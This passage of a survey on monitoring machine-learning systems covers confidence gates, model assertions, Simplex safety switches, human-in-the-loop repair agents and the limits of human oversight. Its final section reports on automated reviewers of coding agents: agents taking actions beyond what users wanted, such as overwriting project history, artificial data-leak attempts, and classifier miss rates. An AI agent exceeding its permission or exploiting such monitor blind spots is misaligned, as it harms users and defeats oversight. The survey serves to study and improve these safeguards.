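| ImageNet, uneven | 4.5 | 2.2 | 50.4 | 58.6 |
| Places365 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| Places365, uneven | 5.6 | 1.7 | 43.5 | 37.1 |

This test favours the method because its groups use the same two scores as the formula. When Kaur and colleagues also grouped the cases by confidence and by how highly the model had ranked the right answer, the gap on ImageNet fell from 33 to 24 points, so the sets were still unreliable for many confident errors. A reviewer would also find a list of 22 categories less useful than a list of four. In a test on photographs of 114 skin conditions, the share of correct sets for the worst-served skin type rose only from 86% to 87%, although the method had no information about anyone's skin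 type.

### Model assertions

Engineers often know things about a task that the training labels don't show. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) reports that deployed models repeat certain kinds of mistake and that short pieces of code can detect many of them. A model assertion is a function that takes the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score, where 0 means it found nothing wrong. At the warehouse, an assertion might flag any kettle that the model marks "resell" but that weighs much less than the manufacturer's listed weight, because a part is probably missing.

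Kang and colleagues took an object detector trained on still photographs and ran it on video of a street at night. It would find a car in one frame, miss it in the next and find it again in the third. Their flicker rule follows each car from frame to frame and fires if the car disappears and reappears within a set time.

Another rule applies to self-driving cars with both a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. One model draws boxes around the objects detected by the camera, and another does the same for the lidar. The rule projects the lidar boxes onto the camera image and counts those that don't overlap any camera box. If the count is above zero, at least one of the models is wrong, but the rule cannot determine which.

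In the third example, from medicine, a model classifies heart rhythms from an electrocardiogram. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, so the rule fires if the model's answer changes from one rhythm to another and back within 30 seconds.

Each rule took at most 60 lines of code. Kang and colleagues measured each rule's precision, the share of its flags that are right, by examining 50 random cases it flagged and counting how many contained a model error.

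| Rule fires when | Precision |
|---|---|
| An object disappears and soon reappears | 96% |
| An object appears only briefly | 88% |
| Three detected vehicles overlap heavily | 100% |
| Camera and lidar models disagree | 98% |
| Heart rhythm changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| A face in one television scene changes identity, gender or hair colour | 100% |

In the remaining cases for the first two rules, the software that follows objects between frames had made the mistake. The samples are so small that even a rule with 50 correct flags out of 50 could have a true precision of about 94%. Precision also doesn't measure how many errors a rule misses. For example, a rule that checks for flickering can't flag a car that the detector misses in every frame.

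In the street video, some of the errors the rules caught had a confidence at about the 94th percentile of all detections. A confidence gate would have had to flag roughly 94% of the detections to catch them. When a detector misses a car completely, it produces no box, so a gate has no confidence to compare with a threshold. For the flicker rule, Kang and colleagues had to estimate the confidence of a missing detection from the boxes in nearby frames.

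The same kind of rule can check people's labels. Kang and colleagues bought labels for 1,000 video frames from Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators, and found 32 errors among 469 labelled objects. A rule that the same object should have the same label in different frames caught four of the errors. It could not have caught an error repeated in every frame, such as a van always labelled as a car.

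### From flags to better models

Flagged cases are also candidates for labelling. Active learning usually picks the cases where the model is least confident, which leaves out confident errors. BAL, an algorithm by Kang and colleagues, instead divides the annotators' time among several rules according to which have helped most so far.

1. In the first round, pick cases at random from those that each rule has flagged, and have annotators label them.
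2. Retrain the model and measure how much less often each rule fires.
3. In the next round, spread a quarter of the labels evenly over the rules. Divide the rest in proportion to the falls measured in step 2, and favour cases with high severity scores.
4. If no rule fires at least 1% less often than before, return to choosing cases at random or by low confidence.

Suppose annotators can label 80 cases, and retraining has cut the flicker rule's alarms by 20% and the overlap rule's by 10%. BAL gives each rule 10 cases, then splits the other 60 into 40 for flicker and 20 for overlap. The algorithm relies on the assumption that a model is more accurate when it sets off fewer alarms, which is plausible only if the rules cover errors that matter.

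On the street video, BAL reached a target accuracy with 40% fewer labels than choosing cases at random or by low confidence. Kang and colleagues ran this comparison only twice because labels were expensive. On the heart data, where they had just one rule, choosing flagged cases worked about as well as choosing low-confidence cases and better than choosing at random.

Some rules can also suggest the correct answer. If a car is present in the first and third frames, software can add it to the second at a position halfway between. If a tracked object is a "car" in nine frames and a "truck" in one, software can change the odd label to "car". Engineers call such automatic guesses weak labels. Kang and colleagues retrained their models on weak labels without any new human ones:

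| Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street video | Mean average precision | 34.4 | 49.9 |
| Self-driving car's camera | Mean average precision | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Heart rhythms | Accuracy | 70.7% | 72.1% |

Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds and names objects. The gain on the street video was large because the detector had been trained only on still images and made many simple errors that could be fixed. The heart model had less room to improve from its one rule.

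Kang and colleagues had not thoroughly tested the rules in systems that must react immediately, where extra checks could cause delays. They also considered biased training data outside the method's scope. The method is also limited because somebody has to think of each rule.

Teams now use simpler rules of this kind. Some teams in Leest and colleagues' focus groups check whether the overall frequency of each prediction matches what they know about the world. If about 10% of cases should be positive, they accept a model that marks 10% as positive. This check can detect a model that suddenly starts marking half of all cases as positive, but a model that picks the wrong 10% will pass. Some teams want more detailed rules about how the model should behave in particular situations. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten, and one participant described colleagues as the team's monitoring tool.

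### The safety switch

A check is useful only if the system has something else to do when a prediction fails it. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a safety switch that blocks an invalid output and replaces it with a conventional program's answer, a fixed safe value or the model's last good output. The fallback can also be a person. At the warehouse, the fixed value could be "put on the holding shelf", which takes up some space but does not destroy a working radio. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring research, describes similar "inference guardrails", including conditions under which a self-driving car must override its model.

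Control engineers have long used a version of this switch called the Simplex architecture. It has a capable but untrusted controller, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two examples with a neural network as the untrusted controller.

In the first, the network balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The monitor computes an instability index, *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *x* lists the two angles and their rates of change, and *P* is a matrix the engineers worked out in advance. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and still. While the index is below 1, the simple controller should be able to recover the pendulum. When the index reaches 1, the simple controller takes over and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. This gap stops the system from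 switching back and forth. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard enough that the network began to lose its balance, the simple controller recovered it.

The second example is a rover that drives along a corridor. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it until a person allows it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the rover's speed near the walls, and the rover still finished the course.

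Both monitors measure the danger directly instead of using the network's confidence, so they can work even when the network is confidently wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this principle as a separation of capability from authority. The learned controller can propose an action, but the monitor determines whether it takes effect. The fallback only has to keep the system safe, so it need not perform as well as the main controller.

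This design is harder to apply to a photo classifier, because no sensor measures how wrong the answer "resell" is. Ashmore and colleagues note that a monitor must also leave the model enough freedom to be useful. If it blocks every answer a conventional program would not have given, the company might as well use the conventional program.

Engineers who cannot write a suitable rule may use a second model as the check, but two models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. If each is wrong on 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25%. If they make exactly the same errors, both are wrong on 5%, and comparing their answers catches none of them. Ashmore and colleagues list the degree of independence between such models as an open problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception in autonomous systems, recommends using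 different algorithms or different kinds of sensor because these are less likely to fail in the same way.

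## The case for feedback between automated checkers and annotators

A gate or an independent check does not change the model. Suppose the warehouse starts accepting furniture, and its model, trained on appliances, classifies 200 chairs a week with low confidence. The gate flags the chairs, reviewers sort them correctly, and the same thing happens the next week. At £1 per review, the company pays £10,400 a year for nearly identical decisions. People who favour feedback argue that detection is of little use unless engineers use the results to repair the model. If they retrain it on the first few hundred labelled chairs, the gate may flag far fewer of the rest, just as CARE referred fewer driving cases to people as it learned.

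In this view, annotators' time is scarce, so software should choose which cases they label, and their labels should then be used to improve the software. In some newer systems, software also checks the labels. Researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and Lenovo produced the most fully specified design, which builds on an earlier system called Scanflow.

### Scanflow

*Scanflow* (Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework that runs each step of a machine learning workflow, such as cleaning the data or training the model, as a separate program. Engineers can attach three more programs: a Tracker that records settings and results, a Checker that looks for abnormal cases, and an Improver that uses the output of the other two to change the model. The Improver keeps the new version only if it scores higher than the old one.

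The Checker in the experiments uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on clean images rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so a large rebuilding error suggests an image differs from the training data. The Checker marks images whose error is above the 80th or below the 20th percentile of errors on the training images. If this marks too few images for the annotator, it moves the limits to the 70th and 30th percentiles, and then to the 60th and 40th. It then picks the most typical of the marked images, a person labels them, and the Improver retrains the model on the old data and the newly labeled images.

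Bravo-Rocca and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and MNIST-C, which has similar images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise. They tried between 10 and 500 human labels. The table gives the average accuracy over the 15 corruptions.

| Method | Accuracy on MNIST-C |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 88.78% |
| Retraining on random images that a person labelled | 91.33% |
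| Retraining on images that the Checker chose and a person labelled | 91.97% |
| Retraining plus a filter that removes noise | 92.60% |

In the last method, a person matched the corrupted images with similar clean images from the training set, and a second network learned from these pairs to clean up each image before the model classified it.

The two middle rows differ only in how the images were chosen, so the gap between them measures the value of the Checker's selection. Labeling random images added 2.55 percentage points, and using the Checker to select them added another 0.64, so about four-fifths of the gain came from having human labels at all. The Checker helped most when there were few labels. With more labels, the two methods increasingly picked the same images from a fixed supply.

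Bravo-Rocca and colleagues also tried retraining the model on its own predictions, with no annotator. Accuracy on the corrupted images was considerably worse than with no retraining, because the model learned from its wrong predictions. This result supports the use of human labels more strongly than it supports the Checker.

### The four agents

A year later, *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models* (Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues, 2022) turned the Checker and Improver into agents, meaning programs that run continuously and react to messages. It also added two more agents, a Supervisor and a Planner.

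1. The Supervisor waits for a trigger, such as a scheduled time or a set number of new cases. It then collects the current model and its training data and passes them to the Checker.
2. The Checker uses an autoencoder to reduce each case to fewer numbers, because the trust score works best that way. It computes the trust score from the distances to nearby training examples, applies a rule that a person has written, and sends the flagged cases to the Improver.
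3. The Improver gives a set number of these cases to an annotator. It makes altered copies of the labelled images, adds them to the training data and retrains the model, starting from the current version rather than from scratch.
4. The Planner receives the result and replaces the model in use if the new one meets a condition, such as a higher overall trust measure.

The altered copies in step 3 are a form of data augmentation. The Improver makes them with a shear, which slides each row of pixels sideways in proportion to its height. With a factor of 0.2, a pixel 10 rows above the base moves two columns, so an upright "1" becomes a slanted "1". The label stays correct, so one answer from the annotator yields several training examples. Bravo-Rocca and colleagues used human labelling only for data such as images. A person can usually label a picture at a glance, but may have to weigh many values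 to label a loan application. A loan application is also harder to alter without making it implausible.

Each message between agents has a type, such as "query", "inform" or "propose", and an agent acts only on types it recognises. The design borrows from the Contract Net Protocol, a 1980 scheme in which one program announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awards it to the most suitable bidder. The Supervisor already knows which agent does the checking, so it assigns the task directly, without bidding. This saves time but makes the system more like a fixed sequence of steps than a negotiation.

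In the formal definition, each agent chooses actions to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, where the reward measures the model's trustworthiness. The agents actually follow fixed instructions, and the researchers left learning better behaviour to future work.

They also assumed that all agents are cooperative, sharing one goal and never coming into conflict. This is reasonable for four programs by the same team, but the system counts the annotator as an agent too. An annotator who is paid per label may care more about speed than accuracy, and no part of the system checks the labels before the Improver trains on them. (A later section covers the damage that biased labels can do.)

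### The rule for unsafe cases

The Checker's rule combines a prediction's confidence with its trust score. In Bravo-Rocca and colleagues' example, a prediction is unsafe if its confidence is between 0.65 and 0.95 and its trust score is below 1. A prediction with a confidence above 0.95 counts as trustworthy whatever its trust score.

| Confidence | Trust score below 1 | Trust score of 1 or more |
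|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 0.65 to 0.95 | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Below 0.65 | Not specified | Not specified |

The rule is meant to catch overconfidence, but it exempts the most confident answers. If the model gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.94 and a trust score of 0.4, the rule flags it. If the confidence is 0.97, the same wrong answer passes. The hairdryer from the previous section, with a confidence of 0.96 and a trust score of 0.5, also passes.

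The exemption saves reviewers' time if nearly all answers above 0.95 are right. That may be true of clean data, but it is a riskier assumption for the corrupted data the system is meant to handle. In a system built around repair, a missed error also does more harm than one wrong output, because the annotator never sees it and the Improver cannot use it to correct the model.

Bravo-Rocca and colleagues don't specify what happens below 0.65. If the Checker flags only the cases the rule describes, it accepts an answer with a confidence of 0.50 and a trust score of 0.4, even though both scores suggest a mistake. They may have intended such cases to go to a person, as under an ordinary confidence gate, but anyone who builds the system has to decide.

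When confidence is between 0.65 and 0.95, the rule flags a case only if both warning signs are present. The faulty kettles from the previous section can have high trust scores, and those that do would pass even at a confidence of 0.70. Flagging a case when either score is low would catch more errors, but it would also send more correct answers to reviewers.

### NetTrustScore

The system uses NetTrustScore to measure whether the model improves. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020) proposed this metric in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?* for comparing neural networks. Despite the similar name, it is very different from the trust score, because it rates a whole model instead of a single case and requires labelled test cases.

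Each answer with confidence *C* gets a score *Q*:

*Q* = *C*^α if the answer is right

*Q* = (1 − *C*)^β if the answer is wrong

Wong and colleagues set α and β to 1. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 then scores 0.9. A wrong answer scores 0.1 at the same confidence and 0.7 at a confidence of 0.3. Raising β to 2 would lower the more confident wrong answer's score from 0.1 to 0.01. They suggest a higher β for uses such as medicine, where overconfident errors can harm patients.

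The next step is to average *Q* over the test cases in each category *z*, which gives *T*(*z*). In the version that Bravo-Rocca and colleagues use, NetTrustScore is the plain average over the *L* categories:

NetTrustScore = (1/*L*) Σ *T*(*z*)

If the warehouse had only two categories, with an average of 0.9 for "resell" and 0.3 for "destroy", its NetTrustScore would be 0.6. Wong and colleagues' general formula instead weights each category by how often it occurs, so if nine in ten items belonged in "resell", the result would be 0.84 and the poor performance on "destroy" would be easier to miss.

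With α and β at 1, NetTrustScore can reward the overconfidence it is supposed to penalise. Suppose a model is right about 60% of kettles and gives every kettle the same confidence *C*. Its average score is

0.6*C* + 0.4(1 − *C*) = 0.4 + 0.2*C*.

If a model is right 60% of the time on a group of cases it cannot tell apart, a calibrated confidence of 0.6 gives a score of 0.52, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.60. A confidence of 1 gives the best score on any such group where the model is right more than half the time.

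NetTrustScore also rises with accuracy. In Wong and colleagues' tests on photographs, ResNet-50 was more confident in its wrong answers than a smaller network, MobileNet-V2, with an average confidence of 0.57 against 0.49. ResNet-50 still had the higher NetTrustScore, 0.78 against 0.74, because it was right more often. If NetTrustScore rises after retraining, engineers can't conclude from this alone that the model has become less overconfident.

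### Testing the four-agent system

Bravo-Rocca and colleagues tested the system on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection with ten kinds of clothing, applying four types of corruption to the images. In each of 20 rounds, the model received a new batch of these images and a person labelled 15 of them, or 300 in total. For comparison, they retrained another copy of the model on 15 randomly chosen images per round.

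The model retrained by the agents had higher accuracy and NetTrustScore on both collections. The gain in NetTrustScore was small for digits and larger for clothing, although one clothing category scored low under both methods. A round took about 20 seconds with the agents and 6 seconds without them, but the extra time hardly matters because retraining runs in the background.

The researchers attribute the better results mainly to the flagged images being more useful for training than random ones. The experiment cannot establish this, because the agents also augmented their images and the random method did not. The researchers ran only two of the four versions of the experiment needed to separate the two effects.

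| | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | Tested | Not tested |
| Images flagged by the Checker | Not tested | Tested |

If shearing the random images had closed the gap, the rule and the trust score would have contributed nothing. The researchers also list reusing the old model's weights among the agents' contributions, so the methods may differ in that way too. The Scanflow experiment is a better test of selection because it retrained the model in the same way on both sets of images. However, its Checker used reconstruction error rather than the trust score, so its gain of 0.64 points is only a rough guide to what the later Checker's selection might add.

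The experiment did not include the Planner, the agent that would have to reject a bad update, so the results don't show whether the system could safely replace a live model. They also don't show that four communicating agents are better than one program that carries out the same steps, because the researchers did not compare the two.

### From labels to reports and code

The group's later work uses language models, first to explain problems to people and then to make repairs. *Feature Engineering for Agents* (Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents CAMA, a system that turns the output of monitoring software into a written report. A drift detector might show that applicants' incomes have changed, and another tool might show how much income affects the model's predictions. CAMA first groups this information by input, without using a language model. A language model then analyses each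 input separately, and a final step combines the analyses into a report that can help engineers decide whether to retrain the model.

The tests of CAMA used three synthetic data sets about loans, benefit eligibility and chronic illness. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote 39 multiple-choice questions for each data set and then tried to answer them from each report. With Llama 3 70B, an open language model, CAMA's reports led to 92.3% correct answers, compared with 59.0% for the next best method. Much of the difference came from missing information, since GPT-4o answered "I don't know" to about a third of the questions with the next best methods' reports and to none with CAMA's. In another test, which used a smaller model, removing CAMA's separate analysis of each input reduced accuracy from 88% to 23%.

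These results suggest that CAMA's reports are more complete. They don't show that an engineer who reads one will make a better decision, because no one used the reports or repaired a model.

KC-Agent is a single language-model agent that repairs models by rewriting the code used to train them (Bravo-Rocca, Guitart and colleagues, 2026). When the data change, it first tries a solution that has worked on similar data. If accuracy on the new data rises by more than 5 percentage points, the agent keeps the result. Otherwise it makes one small change at a time, such as adjusting a setting or trying another type of model, and reverses any change that doesn't help.

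Across five data sets, three of them synthetic, the repaired models averaged 76.8% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for the best competing agent. The slower method alone reached 76.2% but took about 141 seconds per repair instead of 13, so remembering past solutions mainly saved time.

Bravo-Rocca and colleagues also prove that the model's score never falls, which follows directly from reversing every change that fails to raise it. The guarantee applies only to the data used for scoring. After many attempts on the same data, a model can score higher on it by luck and still do worse on new cases.

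KC-Agent includes no annotator, but it still needs labels to calculate accuracy on new data. At the warehouse, somebody would have to sort a sample of chairs before the agent could measure whether its changes had helped. The researchers also cite evidence that coordination between several agents can reduce performance once a single agent is capable enough. This is a notable change from 2022, when the group credited its results to the agents' joint work.

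### Repairing written rules

Feedback can also repair written rules. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at SF Express, a Chinese delivery company, that recommends whether to approve or reject appeals over who is liable for damaged parcels. Human auditors still decide every case as part of their normal work, so the company gets labels at no extra cost.

The system compares its answers with the auditors' decisions and groups the errors by whether a rule is missing, a rule is wrong, or two rules conflict. After at least five similar errors, a person or a language model writes a correction, and the system tests it on past cases. This test, called a regression gate, blocks corrections that cause errors on cases the rules already handled correctly.

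The method uncovered undocumented knowledge. For example, auditors sometimes began a comment with "C:", which meant that they were reassigning liability and therefore approving the appeal. The company's software also displayed the current liability code rather than the original one. Rules that relied on this code lowered accuracy from 90% to 70% in one round, and the team traced the errors to the software's display.

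Zha and colleagues evaluated an ordinary program-code version of the rules on 3,349 cases from a 22-day deployment study. About three-quarters of appeals deserve approval, so a system that approves everything is a useful baseline.

| Cases | Approve everything | Corrected rules |
|---|---|---|
| 993 used to develop the rules | 74.6% | 79.6% |
| 1,462 held out | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| 894 from a recent week | 74.6% | 76.8% |

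The gain on held-out cases is less than one percentage point. Accuracy understates the value of the rules, since a system that approves every appeal never finds one that should be rejected. Even so, the table gives only modest support for the method. On another 139 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right action 82.7% of the time without rules and 77.2% with the human-corrected rules, although the rules did help it assign cases to the right category.

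The regression gate has better support. When an experienced practitioner replaced the 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree without using the gate, accuracy fell to 66.8%, below the result with no rules. When language models automated the corrections, a set of repairs that had taken about 70 hours of experts' time cost between $5 and $10, with similar accuracy.

Zha and colleagues warn that the auditors saw the system's recommendation before deciding. If the recommendation influenced them, some of the system's errors were labeled as correct, and the measured accuracy is too high by an unknown amount. They propose a study in which auditors decide without seeing the recommendation.

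### Checking the annotators

Software can also look for mistakes in annotators' work, which the four-agent system assumes is correct. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that gives customer support staff two replies suggested by a language model. Staff record which reply is better, whether they used it and why, which retrieved documents were relevant, and what information was missing. A human expert and a language model then compare these annotations with what the staff member told the customer. If someone marks a document as irrelevant but relies on it in the reply, the annotation is probably wrong.

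In a trial with 40 staff and more than 5,000 cases, this shortened the time between model updates from three months to weeks. Zhao and colleagues tested the automated check by training models on the same batch of annotations with and without it. The check removed 14.3% of the examples for the model that finds documents and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies.

| Measure | With check | Without check |
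|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents among the top 75 results | 0.708 | 0.670 |
| Overlap between the model's citations and a person's | 0.131 | 0.112 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.703 | 0.696 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.880 | 0.880 |

The check improved document search and citations but did not make replies correct more often. This comparison isolates the effect of checking better than the 2022 experiment isolates the effect of selection. The first two figures without the check are identical to those Zhao and colleagues report for models trained on an older set of annotations. This may be a coincidence, but an independent replication is desirable.

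Airbnb did not use the language model to identify missing information, because this requires practical knowledge of the job. Reviewers' agreement with staff annotations of missing information was 76.5% when staff made them during the conversation and 63.9% when they made them afterwards. The delay made little difference for the other annotations.

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes human review as a counterpart to automated feedback when engineers improve AI agents. Automated checks work best when annotators make occasional, unrelated mistakes, because a model trained on mostly correct labels can disagree with the few wrong ones. They can fail when annotators make the same mistake repeatedly. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 labelled documents in which unclear boundaries between categories led to frequent, systematic errors. A model trained on those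 labels learned the errors and gave the wrong labels high confidence. Software that looked for disagreement between the model and the labels could not measure the error rate, so people had to review the documents.

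## The case against relying on human reviewers

The gates, checks and repair systems described so far mostly send their hardest cases to a person, and their designers assume that this person will usually get them right. Sceptics argue that this asks too much of reviewers, because automation leaves them with the kind of work people do worst, and that a reviewer's approval can make a faulty system look safe. Most still want people involved, but to measure and audit the whole system rather than approve its outputs one at a time.

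### The ironies of automation

The classic version of this argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft. Automation in these settings leaves the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could stay attentive for no more than about half an hour when watching a display where little happened. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

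Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After years of only watching, the expert may perform like a beginner. But operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also noted that the first automated plants depended on people who had learned to do the work by hand, which later generations would not have done.

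If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator also faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because they have no reliable way to tell which of the computer's decisions are wrong.

A gate solves part of the monitoring problem. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare failures, and a gate is a kind of alarm. The warehouse's reviewers receive 200 flagged items a week, about a third of them wrong, instead of watching 1,000 mostly correct decisions. However, the gate doesn't flag errors the model makes with high confidence, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working. The gate may also make the skill problem worse, because if the model handles all the ordinary kettles, new reviewers may never learn what one looks like.

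Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She rejected making the computer fail more often to keep them alert, because they would stop trusting it. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, since their operators get so little practice.

### Oversight as false reassurance

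In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and found that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them.

Suppose a benefits office uses an algorithm that often marks honest claimants as fraudsters. When critics object, the office replies that a caseworker approves every decision. If the caseworker can't recognise the algorithm's mistakes, this approval protects nobody, but it helps the office justify keeping the algorithm. When a claimant wrongly loses benefits, the office and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the caseworker.

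If Green is right, adding a human reviewer can be worse than having none, because without one the office would have to defend the algorithm's accuracy. This argument depends on how badly reviewers perform, which a later section examines.

### When output outgrows review

Even good reviewers have limited time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) explains how this can happen with generative AI, which lets people easily produce more material for review while the number of qualified reviewers grows slowly. Once the volume stays above what reviewers can handle, they still approve each output but no longer examine it properly.

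At the warehouse, a reviewer with 40 hours a week can spend 12 minutes on each of 200 flagged items. If the company grows to 5,000 items a week and the gate still flags a fifth, the reviewer has only 2.4 minutes for each of 1,000 items. The company would still record every one as approved by a person. It could instead lower the threshold so that the gate flags only 200 items, but coverage would rise from 80% to 96%, and the model would decide many doubtful cases alone.

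*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Hiring more reviewers may not close this gap, because a company with enough staff may still skip reviews to save time or money. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes limiting how much material enters review, so that reviewers always have time to examine what they approve.

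### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act relies on the kind of oversight that the sceptics distrust. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice and deal with anomalies, override an output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it.

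The article therefore recognises that reviewers can fail, but knowing about automation bias does not give them more time or skill. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that such rules assume reviewers can scrutinise everything they approve, regardless of volume.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Most high-risk systems would have had to comply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the deadline, partly because technical standards were late. The new dates are:

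- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

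### Moving responsibility to organisations

Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main control on government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the case through a democratic process and approval had been given. The benefits office would have to test whether caseworkers can spot the algorithm's mistakes before relying on them to do so.

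Companies have no equivalent of a public vote, but they can still monitor a system as a whole. A reviewer in one warehouse might see two working radios marked for destruction and consider it unimportant. The provider, with records from 50 warehouses, could see that the model had started rejecting radios everywhere.

*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports the views of Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, who says that people asked to approve one action after another soon do it poorly. Amazon uses narrow permissions and automated safeguards to limit the damage an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) can do. Each agent has its own identity, the logs record on whose behalf it acted, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for what it does. Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running such agents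 and would benefit if customers stopped reviewing every action.

Responsibility gives people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database. To prevent that, the sceptics need software that can check individual actions.

### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer is usually a language model with written instructions to accept or reject another system's output.

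1. Write the policy, including what to reject, what exceptions to allow and what counts as permission. The policy in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, for example, covers sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, weakening security and causing irreversible damage.
2. Choose what information the reviewer receives. It needs evidence about the output, but the other system's own account of its work may mislead it.
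3. Have people label a set of cases, and compare their labels with the reviewer's decisions. Count false alarms (acceptable cases it rejects) separately from misses (unacceptable cases it accepts).
4. Set a threshold for the reviewer's score. If the reviewer answers only yes or no, engineers can make it stricter or more lenient by changing its instructions.
5. Decide when to escalate. Doubtful cases can go to a slower, more careful model or to a person.
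6. Keep auditing. People label an audit sample of the reviewer's decisions to find out whether its error rates have changed.

A reviewer can sound convincing and be wrong, so it matters to compare its answers with human labels. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested four small language models on 49 cases with yes-or-no questions about compliance with rules such as the AI Act. The models agreed with the human labels 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, while a coin toss would agree about 50% of the time. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

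Dussert's system, GovLLM, also shows how thresholds and escalation can work when there are several criteria. A reviewer gives an output a score *s* between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and the software combines the scores using weights *w* that add up to 1:

overall score = Σ *w* × *s*

Each criterion also has its own minimum. Suppose a model that writes to customers scores 0.9 for accuracy (weight 0.6) and 0.4 for data protection (weight 0.4). Its overall score is 0.70, but if the minimum for data protection is 0.5, the software stops using the model. When several reviewers' scores differ by more than a set amount, the case goes to a person. Dussert has not yet tested whether such disagreements identify the cases that need a person.

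An automated reviewer can make things up, just as the system it checks can. A reviewer built on a similar model may also make the same mistakes as that system, a problem the next section covers.

### Automated approval of coding agents' actions

The best-documented reviewers in use check the actions of coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying attention. Auto mode replaces most requests with automated review.

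Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. Other actions go to a classifier based on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which first gives a quick yes-or-no answer under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, the model reviews the action again and reasons before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system asks the user.

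Anthropic measured false alarms on real actions by its employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Measure | Quick answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real unwanted actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

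The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user's request to tidy a proposed code change does not give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

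The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left out the explanations so that a persuasive excuse could not affect the decision. It also found that the classifier performed worse when given the agent's messages and the results of its commands. More information can help if it is evidence rather than argument. When OpenAI gave a code reviewer access to the whole codebase and let it run the code, the reviewer found more serious faults and raised fewer false alarms.

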